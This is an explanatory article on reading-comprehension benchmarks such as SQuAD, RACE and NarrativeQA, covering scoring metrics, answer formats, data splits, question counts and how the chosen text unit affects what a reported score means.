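# Question counts, data splits and text units in reading-comprehension benchmarks, and what they mean for a reported score

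## What a reading-comprehension benchmark measures

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of texts, questions about them, and the answers its makers accept as correct. Researchers test a system, a program that takes in a text and a question and produces an answer, and report the percentage of questions it gets right. The text given with a question is called the passage. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, quote a general definition of the task from Burges (2013): a machine comprehends a passage if, for any question about it that most native speakers could answer correctly, the machine can give an answer those speakers would accept. A benchmark can include only some of these questions, and its scores are based on those.

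### Scoring an answer

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, consists of questions that crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) illustrate it in *SQuAD* with a short passage on precipitation and three questions about it. According to the passage, precipitation falls under gravity, its main forms include drizzle, sleet, graupel and hail, and droplets grow by colliding with other drops or with ice crystals within a cloud. The table compares the crowdworkers' answers, which serve as reference answers, with those of an imaginary system.

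| Question, in brief | Reference answer | System's answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes precipitation fall? | gravity | gravity | 1 | 1 |
| Which main form is missing from a list of five others? | graupel | hail | 0 | 0 |
| Where do droplets collide with ice crystals? | within a cloud | a cloud | 0 | 0.67 |
| Average | | | 33.3% | 55.6% |

Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if what remains is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. In the third row the system's answer shrinks to "cloud" and the reference to "within cloud". All of the system's words occur in the reference, so precision is 1. Half of the reference's words occur in the system's answer, so recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

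F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

Most people would accept "a cloud". Rajpurkar and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting at least two more answers to every question in SQuAD's development and test sets, and by giving a system its best score against any of the answers. If one of the extra crowdworkers had marked just "cloud", "a cloud" would earn full marks on both exact match and F1.

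People also score below 100% on these metrics. When Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answers as a system's output and scored them against the other workers' answers, they got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

### Answer formats

SQuAD requires the answer to be a span, a stretch of words copied from the passage. Bai and Wang (2021), in *More Than Reading Comprehension*, a survey of 47 datasets, list this as one of four common formats. The other three are multiple choice, where the system picks from a short list of options; fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, where the question is a sentence with a word or phrase missing; and free-form, where the system writes an answer in its own words. Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*,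 add yes/no questions as a separate type.

Questions in several of these formats can test the same fact. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), another survey, illustrates this with the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879". To answer "When was Einstein born?", a system might have to select "1879" in the sentence, choose between 1879 and 1880, or generate the year. In a yes/no format, it might have to answer "Was Einstein born in 1880?"

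The answer format affects how to interpret a percentage score. Random guessing gets 25% on average on a test with four options per question, whereas Rajpurkar and colleagues measured 1.3% exact match for random guesses on SQuAD's test questions. The format also limits which questions a benchmark can include. A span format rules out questions whose answers the passage only implies. Multiple choice allows those questions but needs plausible wrong options. Free-form answers allow any question but are the hardest to score, since the reference answer is rarely the only good one.

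### Training, development and test portions

When SQuAD appeared, research teams usually trained their systems on most of the dataset's questions and needed others, new to the systems, to test what they had learned. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore used a split, or division of the data, that put 80% of their articles into a training set, 10% into a development set and 10% into a test set.

A team fits the system's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, on the training set. It compares versions of the system on the development set, which many papers call the validation set, and keeps the best one. It then runs that version on the test set and reports the result.

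A score on the training questions would be a nearly worthless measure of reading. The model that Rajpurkar and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 91.7% on its training set and 51.0% on the development set. The development set is a better measure, but a team that tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck on those questions, so that version's score will tend to overstate how well it does on new ones. The test set exists to reveal this overstatement. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) identifies the test set as the portion that needs the most careful design, because its questions should resemble what the system will encounter in use.

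SQuAD's test questions are secret. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) describes how teams are scored on them. A team uploads code that works on the public development set, and the organisers rerun it with the hidden test set in place of the development set.

The names of the splits can mislead, though. According to the handout *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021), staff of the Stanford course could not give students the secret test questions, so they used half of the official development set, plus some newly written questions, as the class's test set. A student's "test" score therefore came mostly from questions that everyone else used for development.

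### Testing general language models

General language models changed this routine because their developers train them on large quantities of ordinary text and can then apply them to a benchmark without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, distinguishes four ways of using such a model. Fine-tuning, the older method, adjusts the model's parameters using thousands of solved examples or more. In the few-shot setting, the parameters stay fixed and the input contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, before the question. The one-shot setting has one example, and the zero-shot setting has an instruction but no examples.

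For the few-shot tests, OpenAI's researchers drew examples at random from a benchmark's training set, tried several numbers of examples on the development set, and used the best number on the test set. A few-shot prompt therefore contained a few dozen of the many thousands of questions in a training set, and a zero-shot prompt contained none.

The score still depends on the test questions, but the split used for testing can change. GPT-3 was often too large to run on the servers that held private test sets, and in those cases OpenAI mostly reported development-set results. When a model is trained on much of the web, its training text may also include the test questions. OpenAI tried to filter them out of GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in.

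Skipping the training portion also weakens exact match as a measure. A system trained on SQuAD has had thousands of examples of short answers, and a general model has not. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave about 4,200 development-set questions from four datasets to eight open models, zero-shot, and had people judge a sample of 1,288 answers. The correlation with the human judgments was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for marking by another language model. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several texts, the model Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% by exact match and 84.6% when the language model marked its answers. Most of that gap comes from wording, so the exact-match score alone greatly understates how well the model did.

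### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Even with perfect marking, a score can mean two things. If a system gets 80 of 100 test questions right, the 80% may describe its performance on those 100 questions, or it may estimate how the system would do on all the questions of the same kind that the makers could have included.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two readings separate names. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in it.

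Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Let x be the probability that a system answers a given question correctly. Benchmark accuracy is the average of x over the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is the average of x over the whole population of questions from which the benchmark is assumed to be a random sample.

The observed score estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but with different uncertainty. If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, one run yields its exact benchmark accuracy. If its answers vary from run to run, as a language model's often do, enough repeated runs will give a precise estimate. Generalized accuracy remains uncertain even after repeated runs, because a different draw of questions might have been easier or harder.

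Two systems can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence on generalized accuracy stays open. Imagine that systems A and B each answer the same 100 questions and never vary their answers:

- both are right on 70 questions
- only A is right on 10
- only B is right on 6
- neither is right on 14

System A scores 80% and system B scores 76%, so A is better by four points on these 100 questions. The evidence about which is better on the wider population of questions comes from the 16 that only one system answered correctly, 10 by A and 6 by B. A may well be the better system, but if the two were equally likely to get each of those 16 right, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 45% of the time.

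Both systems answer the same questions, so their results have to be compared question by question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) likens this to a medical trial that measures the same patients before and after treatment, where treating the two sets of measurements as independent would be a mistake.

NIST researchers found the same pattern in real data when they tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. None of the three is a reading-comprehension benchmark, but the definitions apply to any set of questions. NIST leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator, who should say which one they mean. Benchmark accuracy is enough to rank the entries on a leaderboard, but a claim that one system reads better than another needs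 at least generalized accuracy.

A SQuAD score estimates how well a model answers the kind of questions that SQuAD's collection procedure produces. The SQuAD team took the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest on a measure of how other pages link to them, sampled 536, discarded paragraphs of fewer than 500 characters, and asked crowdworkers for up to five questions on each remaining paragraph. The score does not measure how well a model would answer a nurse's questions about a patient's file, for example. Even on questions like SQuAD's, a high score does not guarantee comprehension. Sugawara and colleagues cite findings that more than 90% of SQuAD questions need only one sentence of the passage, and that models trained on SQuAD kept their answers when researchers deleted part of the question.

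### Question count, split and text unit

How far a score reaches beyond the questions behind it depends partly on three decisions that a benchmark's makers take early on.

One choice is how many questions to include, and in particular how many to test on. In the example of A and B, the result depended on 16 questions, and a longer test would have supplied more of them. A dataset's advertised total is a poor guide to the number of test questions. SQuAD's title gives a total of over 100,000 questions, but most of them are training questions, which don't count toward any reported test score.

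A benchmark's creators must also decide how large each split is and how to assign questions to it. SQuAD assigned whole articles, so a system never trains on a paragraph from a test article. If it had assigned individual questions at random, a system could have trained on one question about the precipitation passage and been tested on another. Its score would then have measured performance on new questions about familiar texts. The split also depends partly on chance, because a second random draw would have put other articles in the test set.

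The third decision is the text unit, or what the benchmark counts as one text. It can be a sentence, a paragraph, a section, an article, a dialogue, a book or a web page. SQuAD has 536 texts if the unit is the article and 23,215 if it is the paragraph. The unit affects how much a system must read before it answers and how many questions share a text. A text that is hard to follow may lower accuracy on all of its questions.

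The text unit can change even when the questions stay the same. Bai and Wang describe a version of SQuAD that removes the passages, so the system must find each answer in a corpus consisting of all of English Wikipedia. This is open-domain question answering, and a score on it measures a different task, though the benchmark's name is nearly the same. The question about water droplets and ice crystals still makes sense without its paragraph, but critics of this version have pointed out that many others do not, because the crowdworkers wrote them while looking at the paragraph.

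## Question counts and splits in the published datasets

Reading-comprehension benchmarks have no standard size or split. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists the question counts of 49 datasets, which range from 488 to 18.87 million. The share of questions in the training split ranges from 43.20% in the Challenge Set of ARC, a collection of school science questions, to 99.86% in BookTest, whose questions are sentences from books with a word missing.

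The table below gives counts for some of the best-known datasets and two newer ones, starting with the largest. Most of the numbers come from the papers that introduced the datasets. The counts for MCTest, HotpotQA, DROP, Natural Questions, QuAC and CoQA, and the splits for TriviaQA, come from Zeng and colleagues, who give CoQA's counts in round thousands.

| Benchmark | Who or what wrote the questions | Total | Training | Development | Test | Training share | Test share |
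|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookTest | Software, from books | 14,180,825 | 14,140,825 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 99.72% | 0.14% |
| Daily Mail | Software, from news summaries | 997,467 | 879,450 | 64,835 | 53,182 | 88.2% | 5.3% |
| Children's Book Test | Software, from children's books | 687,343 | 669,343 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 97.4% | 1.5% |
| CNN | Software, from news summaries | 387,420 | 380,298 | 3,924 | 3,198 | 98.2% | 0.8% |
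| Natural Questions | Users of Google search | 323,045 | 307,373 | 7,830 | 7,842 | 95.1% | 2.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers | 151,054 | 130,319 | 11,873 | 8,862 | 86.3% | 5.9% |
| CoQA | Crowdworkers in conversation | 127,000 | 110,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 86.6% | 7.9% |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | 112,779 | 90,564 | 7,405 | 14,810 | 80.3% | 13.1% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Crowdworkers | 107,702 | 87,599 | 10,570 | 9,533 | 81.3% | 8.9% |
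| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | 102,841 | 92,549 | 5,166 | 5,126 | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| QuAC | Crowdworkers in conversation | 98,275 | 83,568 | 7,354 | 7,353 | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| RACE | Teachers, for school exams | 97,687 | 87,866 | 4,887 | 4,934 | 89.9% | 5.1% |
| DROP | Crowdworkers | 96,567 | 77,409 | 9,536 | 9,622 | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| TriviaQA, Web | Trivia enthusiasts | 95,956 | 76,496 | 9,951 | 9,509 | 79.7% | 9.9% |
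| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | Trivia enthusiasts | 77,582 | 61,888 | 7,993 | 7,701 | 79.8% | 9.9% |
| NarrativeQA | Crowdworkers | 46,765 | 32,747 | 3,461 | 10,557 | 70.0% | 22.6% |
| MCTest, mc500 | Crowdworkers | 2,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 600 | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| NoCha | Readers of the books | 1,001 pairs | 0 | 0 | 1,001 pairs | 0% | 100% |
| MCTest, mc160 | Crowdworkers | 640 | 280 | 120 | 240 | 43.8% | 37.5% |
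| LongBench v2 | Educated annotators | 503 | 0 | 0 | 503 | 0% | 100% |

The rows for BookTest, HotpotQA and NewsQA differ from those in the survey. *Embracing data abundance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2016) describes two development sets and two test sets for BookTest, each with 10,000 questions. One set in each pair covers missing names and the other covers missing common nouns. Zeng and colleagues counted only one development set and one test set, so they calculated a training share of 99.86% instead of the correct 99.72%.

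HotpotQA also has two test sets, and the survey's total of 105,374 includes only one of them. Adding the 7,405 questions in the other gives 112,779, which rounds to the 113,000 that Dzendzik and colleagues list.

For NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, the survey gives about 119,000 questions and a test set of 6,000. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016, *NewsQA*) collected 119,633 questions but ran their experiments only on the 102,841 for which at least two crowdworkers had agreed on an answer. The scores in that paper therefore come from 5,126 test questions.

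SQuAD version 1.0 has 107,785 questions, the total given in the original paper. The three splits of version 1.1 add up to 107,702.

### Why the builders chose so differently

MCTest, which Microsoft researchers released in 2013, consists of short children's stories with four multiple-choice questions each. Its two sets, mc500 and mc160, have 2,000 and 640 questions. Test sets of 5% would have held only 100 and 32 questions, so the test portions had to take a large share, which left little to train on. This shortage mattered less for MCTest's original baseline, which used hand-written rules, than for neural networks, which learn from many examples.

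Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, used software to generate nearly 1.4 million questions from articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites. Earlier collections, they wrote, had only hundreds of examples and were mostly useful for testing. They blamed this lack of training data for the near-absence of supervised learning, or learning from solved examples, in reading comprehension. Both websites summarised each article in a few bullet points beside it. The software took a bullet point, blanked out one name and made that name the answer. For example, the answer to "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says" is Oisin Tymon. The software also replaced every name in the question and the article with an arbitrary code, so that a system could not answer from general knowledge.

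Hermann and colleagues split the CNN and Daily Mail articles by date rather than by percentage, using March 2015 for development, April 2015 for testing and all earlier months for training. The number of test questions therefore depended on how much each outlet published that April. The Daily Mail test set has 53,182 questions and the CNN test set has 3,198.

In *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015), Hill, Bordes and colleagues applied the same idea to copyright-free books to create the Children's Book Test. Their software takes 21 consecutive sentences, deletes a word from the last one, and offers ten candidate words. They assigned whole books to the three splits before generating any questions.

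Bajgar and colleagues at IBM took automatic question generation furthest. Training a model took about two hours on the Children's Book Test and about two days on the Daily Mail questions, so they thought the existing datasets left much of the available computing power unused. They applied the Children's Book Test procedure to thousands more books, which took almost no extra work per question, and put almost all the resulting questions in the training portion.

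Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write questions because they judged the existing datasets too small or semi-synthetic. They asked the workers to spend four minutes on each paragraph and paid $9 an hour, so a paragraph cost about 60 cents in wages, or 13 cents per question. At the recommended speed, the extra answers to each development and test question cost about 6 cents apiece, so a test question cost nearly twice as much as a training question.

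The gap widened in SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the paragraph does not answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, collected an average of 4.8 human answers per development and test question. They asked workers to spend a minute on each question and paid $10.50 an hour, which comes to about 84 cents per question and roughly $17,000 for the 20,735 questions in the two sets. Such costs probably help explain why test sets stayed near 10,000 questions in datasets of very different sizes.

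Trischler and colleagues built NewsQA with three groups of crowdworkers. The first group wrote questions after seeing only an article's headline and summary points. An average of 2.73 people from the second group then looked for each question's answer in the full article. The third group chose among the answers for the 43.2% of questions on which the second group had not agreed. The team put 90% of the articles into the training set and 5% into each of the development and test sets.

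Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built RACE from school exams. They argued that questions produced by software or crowdworkers make a dataset very noisy, and cited human accuracy of only 82% on the Children's Book Test. Teachers had already written and vetted thousands of English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, and three public websites had collected them. People answer about 95% of the resulting questions correctly.

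The supply of exam questions is limited, though, and cleaning reduces it. Lai and colleagues began with 519,878 questions. They dropped those without exactly four options, those that relied on images or tables, and those containing the words "underlined" or "paragraph", since the plain text had lost that formatting. They also removed duplicate articles and answers that two text-recognition programs had read differently from an image. Fewer than a fifth of the questions remained, but that was still enough for neural networks, so a 90/5/5 split was practical.

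ARC draws on a smaller stock of exam questions. Its Challenge Set contains only the 2,590 questions that two simple algorithms both got wrong. Of these, 1,172 are in the test set and 1,119 in the training set, which gives the Challenge Set the lowest training share in the survey.

Some datasets use questions that people had asked or written for other purposes. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then looked for texts that might answer them. They collected the questions first to avoid a bias in datasets like SQuAD, whose question writers can see the passage and echo its wording. The web version of TriviaQA keeps only the questions for which a search found at least one page containing the answer, 95,956 of the original 110,495.

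NarrativeQA contains questions about whole books and film scripts. A typical story runs to about 60,000 words and punctuation marks, far too long for a paid annotator to read. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) therefore had crowdworkers write about 30 questions from each plot summary of about 650 words. The researchers split the dataset by story and put 355 stories in the test set, an unusually large share.

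The newest benchmarks in the table have no training set. LongBench v2 (2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, and NoCha (2024) has 1,001 pairs of claims about works of fiction, with one true and one false claim in each pair. Both test general language models, which do not need a training set from the benchmark. Each question also requires a person to do a lot of reading before writing it, so a training set the size of SQuAD's would have been very expensive.

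### Test share and test count

A test share is the number of test questions divided by the total number of questions, so adding training questions lowers it even if the test set stays the same. Each of BookTest's test sets has 10,000 questions, or 0.07% of the dataset. SQuAD 1.1's test set has 9,533 questions, or 8.9% of a dataset less than a hundredth the size of BookTest. If BookTest had only 100,000 training questions, the same test sets would each make up about 7% of the total.

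The Daily Mail and RACE test sets each contain about 5% of their dataset's questions, but the Daily Mail set has 53,182 and the RACE set has 4,934. NarrativeQA has about a seventh as many questions as Natural Questions but more test questions.

The width of a confidence interval, the range of plausible true values around a score, depends on the number of test questions, not on their share of the dataset.

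Having more training questions can also raise the score itself. Bajgar and colleagues trained the same type of model on BookTest instead of the Children's Book Test and tested it on questions from the Children's Book Test. They had removed every edition of the development and test books from BookTest's training portion. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points on missing names and 14.8 points on missing common nouns, whereas better model designs trained on the original data had gained only 1 and 2.1 points. A difference between two scores on the same test questions may therefore reflect the amount of training data more than the model design.

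### One name, several test sets

A benchmark's name often covers more than one set of test questions. For example, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tested a neural system that scored 85.8% F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0. In version 2.0, 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions have no answer in the accompanying paragraph, and a system earns full marks on them only by declining to answer. A program that declines every question therefore gets 48.9%.

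SQuAD 2.0's test set also drops more than half of the answerable questions in version 1.1, keeping 4,530 of 9,533. The team removed articles for which it had collected no unanswerable questions, as well as questions by crowdworkers who had written 25 or fewer on an article.

Authors also do not always report scores for both SQuAD's public development set and its hidden test set. For example, the NewsQA paper by Trischler and colleagues gives one system's SQuAD 1.1 F1 scores on both sets, 70.0% on development and 70.3% on test, but only a development score, 70.9%, for the team's own system. Tuning on the development set can widen the gap between the two scores. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tried three systems on SQuAD 2.0 that decline to answer when their estimated probability that a question is unanswerable exceeds a threshold. The researchers set that threshold on the development questions,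 and all three systems scored 0.5 to 2.5 F1 points lower on the test questions. The test set also contains different articles, so the threshold may not account for the whole drop.

RACE combines a middle-school test set of 1,436 questions with a high-school one of 3,498. NLP-progress' *Question answering*, a web page that collects published results, shows separate scores for the two sets and for RACE as a whole. XLNet, a language model from 2019, got 85.45% on the middle-school questions, 80.21% on the high-school questions and 81.75% overall. The overall score sits closer to the high-school score because 71% of the test questions come from there:

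0.29 × 85.45 + 0.71 × 80.21 ≈ 81.7

An older system on the same page scored 60.2% on the middle-school questions and 50.3% on the high-school ones. Anyone comparing RACE scores needs to know which test set each comes from, because papers don't always use the name for the whole dataset. *EMBRACE* (2023), for example, uses only the high-school test questions but calls them "the RACE corpus".

Besides the Web and Wikipedia versions of TriviaQA in the table, Joshi and colleagues released the full collection of 110,495 questions for research on open-domain question answering. They also had a person check part of the development and test data, and published a "verified" set of 1,975 items whose documents contain all the facts needed to answer.

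The Web and Wikipedia versions also differ in what counts as one test item. A web search tends to return many pages that state the same answer, so Joshi and colleagues treat each pairing of a question with a page as a separate item. A fact usually appears only once in Wikipedia, so they pool a question's articles into a single item. The Web version has 65,059 documents for its 9,509 test questions, and a question with more pages counts for more in the average.

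The test set of Natural Questions has 7,842 questions that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia page that may or may not contain the answer. In 2019, Google researchers built an open-domain version, often called NQ-Open. They removed the page, so a system has to search all of Wikipedia, and kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). Their test set is the 3,610 questions that met this limit out of 7,830 in the original development set. The two test sets therefore have no questions in common, even if papers reporting scores on them call both Natural Questions.

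HotpotQA has two separate test sets of 7,405 questions each, one for each setting of the task. In the "distractor" setting, a system receives ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts it needs. In the "fullwiki" setting, it has to search the introductory paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, and scores are much lower.

A paper may also report on only part of a benchmark. The Children's Book Test has 2,500 test questions for each of four kinds of missing word (names, common nouns, verbs and prepositions). Hill and colleagues found that people need the wider story to guess names and nouns but can mostly do without it for verbs and prepositions. Bajgar and colleagues noted that all recent publications had concentrated on names and nouns. A typical score on this benchmark therefore comes from 2,500 questions, a quarter of the full test set.

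A system can answer NarrativeQA's 10,557 test questions from either the plot summaries or the full books and scripts, and Kočiský and colleagues treat these as separate tasks. The best entry for summaries on the NLP-progress page, from 2018, scores 44.69 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answers. The best entry for full stories scores 32.0, although it is two years newer.

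## The units in which source texts are counted

The number of texts in a benchmark depends on what its makers count as one text, and that unit is often larger than the passage a system reads. SQuAD has 536 articles, but a system answers each question from one paragraph. The Children's Book Test has 108 books, but each passage is 20 sentences long. Two benchmarks with similar numbers of texts can therefore differ greatly in total length.

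### What counts as one text

DREAM consists of multiple-choice questions about short conversations, and each conversation counts as one text. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019) collected the conversations from English exams for Chinese learners. The conversations average 85.9 tokens, and the longest has 1,290. In one, a woman mentions that tomorrow is Christmas Day, a man says his birthday is in two days, and a question asks for the date of his birthday.

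MCTest counts stories, which have about 150 to 300 words according to *Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering* (2020).

DROP and RACE both count passages. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) took *DROP*'s passages from Wikipedia. They looked for narrative text with many numbers, such as summaries of American football games, because they wanted questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic, like "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" Passages in DROP's test set average 195 words. RACE's passages come from school exams and have an average length of 231 in the middle-school part and 353 in the high-school part. Lai and colleagues don't name the unit, but it is presumably words.

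In QuAC, the unit is a section of a Wikipedia article about a person. Choi, He and colleagues (2018) paired two crowdworkers for each conversation. One, the "student", saw only the section's heading and the article's first paragraph, and asked questions to find out what the section contained. The other, the "teacher", answered by selecting stretches of the section. Sections in the test set average 446 tokens. QuAC also has dialogues, but they are questions and answers about the source text, whereas DREAM's dialogues are the source texts.

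Rajpurkar and colleagues count SQuAD's source texts in articles, though a system reads only one paragraph per question. They kept an average of 43 paragraphs per article, and crowdworkers wrote between four and five questions on a typical paragraph. The gap between the text counted and the text read is even larger in the Children's Book Test, whose makers count whole books but give a system 20 sentences per question.

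NarrativeQA counts whole books and film scripts, even for the task in which a system reads only plot summaries. The dataset has 1,572 stories of about 60,000 tokens each, which is about a quarter as many texts as DREAM has but roughly 170 times as many tokens in total.

Natural Questions provides one Wikipedia page for each question. The choice of page can determine the correct answer, because a system should report no answer if the page doesn't contain one. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examines 800 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset. Some are factual questions with answers elsewhere on the web, either in a Wikipedia article that Google's search did not return or outside Wikipedia.

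MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of questions that people typed into the Bing search engine, supplies about ten short passages per question. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) extracted the passages automatically from the web pages that Bing returned. The dataset has 1,010,916 questions, 8,841,823 passages and 3,563,535 web documents, so its number of "texts" could reasonably mean the number of passages, documents or sets of passages supplied with each question.

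### Questions per text

The table shows the number of texts and questions in each test set, ordered from most to fewest questions per text. The text counts for SQuAD, DROP, QuAC, RACE and DREAM come from the papers on those datasets. The NewsQA count is 5% of its 12,744 articles, the share that Trischler and colleagues assigned to the test set. The other text counts come from the survey by Zeng and colleagues.

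| Benchmark | Text unit | Texts in test set | Questions in test set | Questions per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test | Book | 5 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Article | 28 | 8,862 | 316.5 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Article | 46 | 9,533 | 207.2 |
| NarrativeQA | Book or script | 355 | 10,557 | 29.7 |
| DROP | Passage | 588 | 9,622 | 16.4 |
| CoQA | Passage | 700 | 10,000 | 14.3 |
| NewsQA | News article | about 637 | 5,126 | about 8 |
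| QuAC | Section | 1,002 | 7,353 | 7.3 |
| Daily Mail | News article | 10,397 | 53,182 | 5.1 |
| MCTest, mc500 | Story | 150 | 600 | 4.0 |
| RACE | Passage | 1,407 | 4,934 | 3.5 |
| CNN | News article | 1,093 | 3,198 | 2.9 |
| DREAM | Dialogue | 1,287 | 2,041 | 1.6 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia page | 7,842 | 7,842 | 1.0 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | Wikipedia article | 13,661 | 7,701 | 0.56 |
| TriviaQA, Web | Web page | 65,059 | 9,509 | 0.15 |

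The Children's Book Test and NarrativeQA have almost the same number of test questions, but the Children's Book Test takes them from five books and NarrativeQA from 355 stories. In the Children's Book Test, the score on missing names alone is based on about 500 questions per book, so one unusual book can affect a fifth of that score. Questions about the same text tend to be easy or hard together, so a score's precision depends on the number of texts as well as the number of questions.

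The ratio of questions to texts depends on the unit in which texts are counted. SQuAD's makers counted articles, which gives 207 questions per text for version 1.1. Counting paragraphs would lower the figure to about five, close to that of the Daily Mail dataset. Both figures are valid. Questions on the same article share a topic and much of its vocabulary, and those on the same paragraph also share the text that a system reads.

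SQuAD 2.0 has more questions per article than version 1.1. Its test set has 39% fewer articles but only 7% fewer questions, because the unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added nearly made up for the questions they dropped.

Both versions of TriviaQA have more texts than questions, with almost seven pages per question in the Web version.

The ratio of questions to texts can also differ between a dataset's training and test sets. In QuAC's training set, several pairs of crowdworkers could discuss the same section, so it has 11,567 dialogues about 6,843 sections, or about 12 questions per section. The test set has one dialogue per section, with about seven questions. Crowdworkers preferred short sections, and these were more likely to get several dialogues, so the average section is 12% longer in the test set.

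DROP's test passages are shorter on average than its training passages (195 words against 213) but have more questions each (16.4 against 13.9).

QuAC also excludes some test questions from the score. Choi and colleagues collected four extra answers for every test question and dropped the questions on which human F1 was below 40, about 10% of the total. This leaves roughly 6,600 questions, or between six and seven per section. They also report scores with those questions included.

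### The level at which each dataset was divided

When a dataset's makers keep larger units of text together in one split, a system can learn less in training about the texts in the test set.

In their survey, Zeng and colleagues list as many pages as questions for each portion of Natural Questions, which suggests that they counted question-page pairs. Two people may ask Google different questions and get the same Wikipedia page. If the dataset's makers divided the pairs without regard to the page, the split keeps test questions out of the training set, but a system may still have trained on some of the test pages.

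Some passages in MS MARCO appear more than once. Ten passages for each of its 1,010,916 questions would make about 10.1 million places, but the dataset has only 8.8 million different passages, so roughly one place in eight must repeat a passage used elsewhere. A split by question could therefore put the same passage in both the training and test sets.

Dua and colleagues divided DROP at random by passage, so all questions about a passage are in the same portion. However, two passages from the same Wikipedia article, or two reports on games by the same football team, can be in different portions. DREAM's makers also kept each dialogue and its questions in the same portion. In RACE, the passage counts for the three portions add up exactly to the total, as expected if no passage is in more than one.

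Even when a dataset is split by passage, the same exam text may end up in both the training and test sets if it appears on two websites and the dataset includes both copies. This is less likely in RACE, where Lai and colleagues removed duplicate articles, and in DREAM, where Sun and colleagues removed duplicate problems.

No section appears in more than one of QuAC's splits. Choi and colleagues don't mention keeping all sections of an article in the same split, so a system might train on a section about a singer's childhood and be tested on one about the same singer's career.

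SQuAD's split by article prevents this kind of overlap. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang kept the same division of articles for SQuAD 2.0, so a system trained on version 1.1 hasn't trained on the articles in the 2.0 test set.

NewsQA is also split randomly by article, but news outlets often publish several articles about one event. A system may train on a report of an arrest and then answer test questions about the trial.

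NewsQA's articles also overlap with those of the CNN dataset. Trischler and colleagues downloaded 90,266 CNN articles with a script that Hermann and colleagues had written for the CNN and Daily Mail datasets, and picked 12,744 of them at random. Zeng and colleagues also list 90,266 articles in the training portion of the CNN dataset. NewsQA's test articles therefore probably all come from that portion, and a system trained on both datasets would have processed them during training, although with different questions.

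ReCoRD, a fill-in-the-blank dataset, also uses CNN and Daily Mail articles. Because anyone could download the older articles with the public script and might use them to cheat, *ReCoRD* (2018) collected another 22,000 articles that Hermann and colleagues had not used, for the development and test sets.

The CNN and Daily Mail datasets are split by date, which resembles the practical use of a news-reading system on articles published after its training. The split keeps later reports out of the training set, so a system can't learn how a story ended before it answers questions about an earlier stage. The system can still train on earlier reports about a story that continued into the test month.

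**Books and stories.** The Children's Book Test and NarrativeQA place each book or story entirely in one split. If they had split by excerpt, a system could have learned the names of a novel's characters, and how they speak, from one chapter and then been tested on another. Keeping books whole prevents this, but the test set may still include sequels to training books or other books by the same author.

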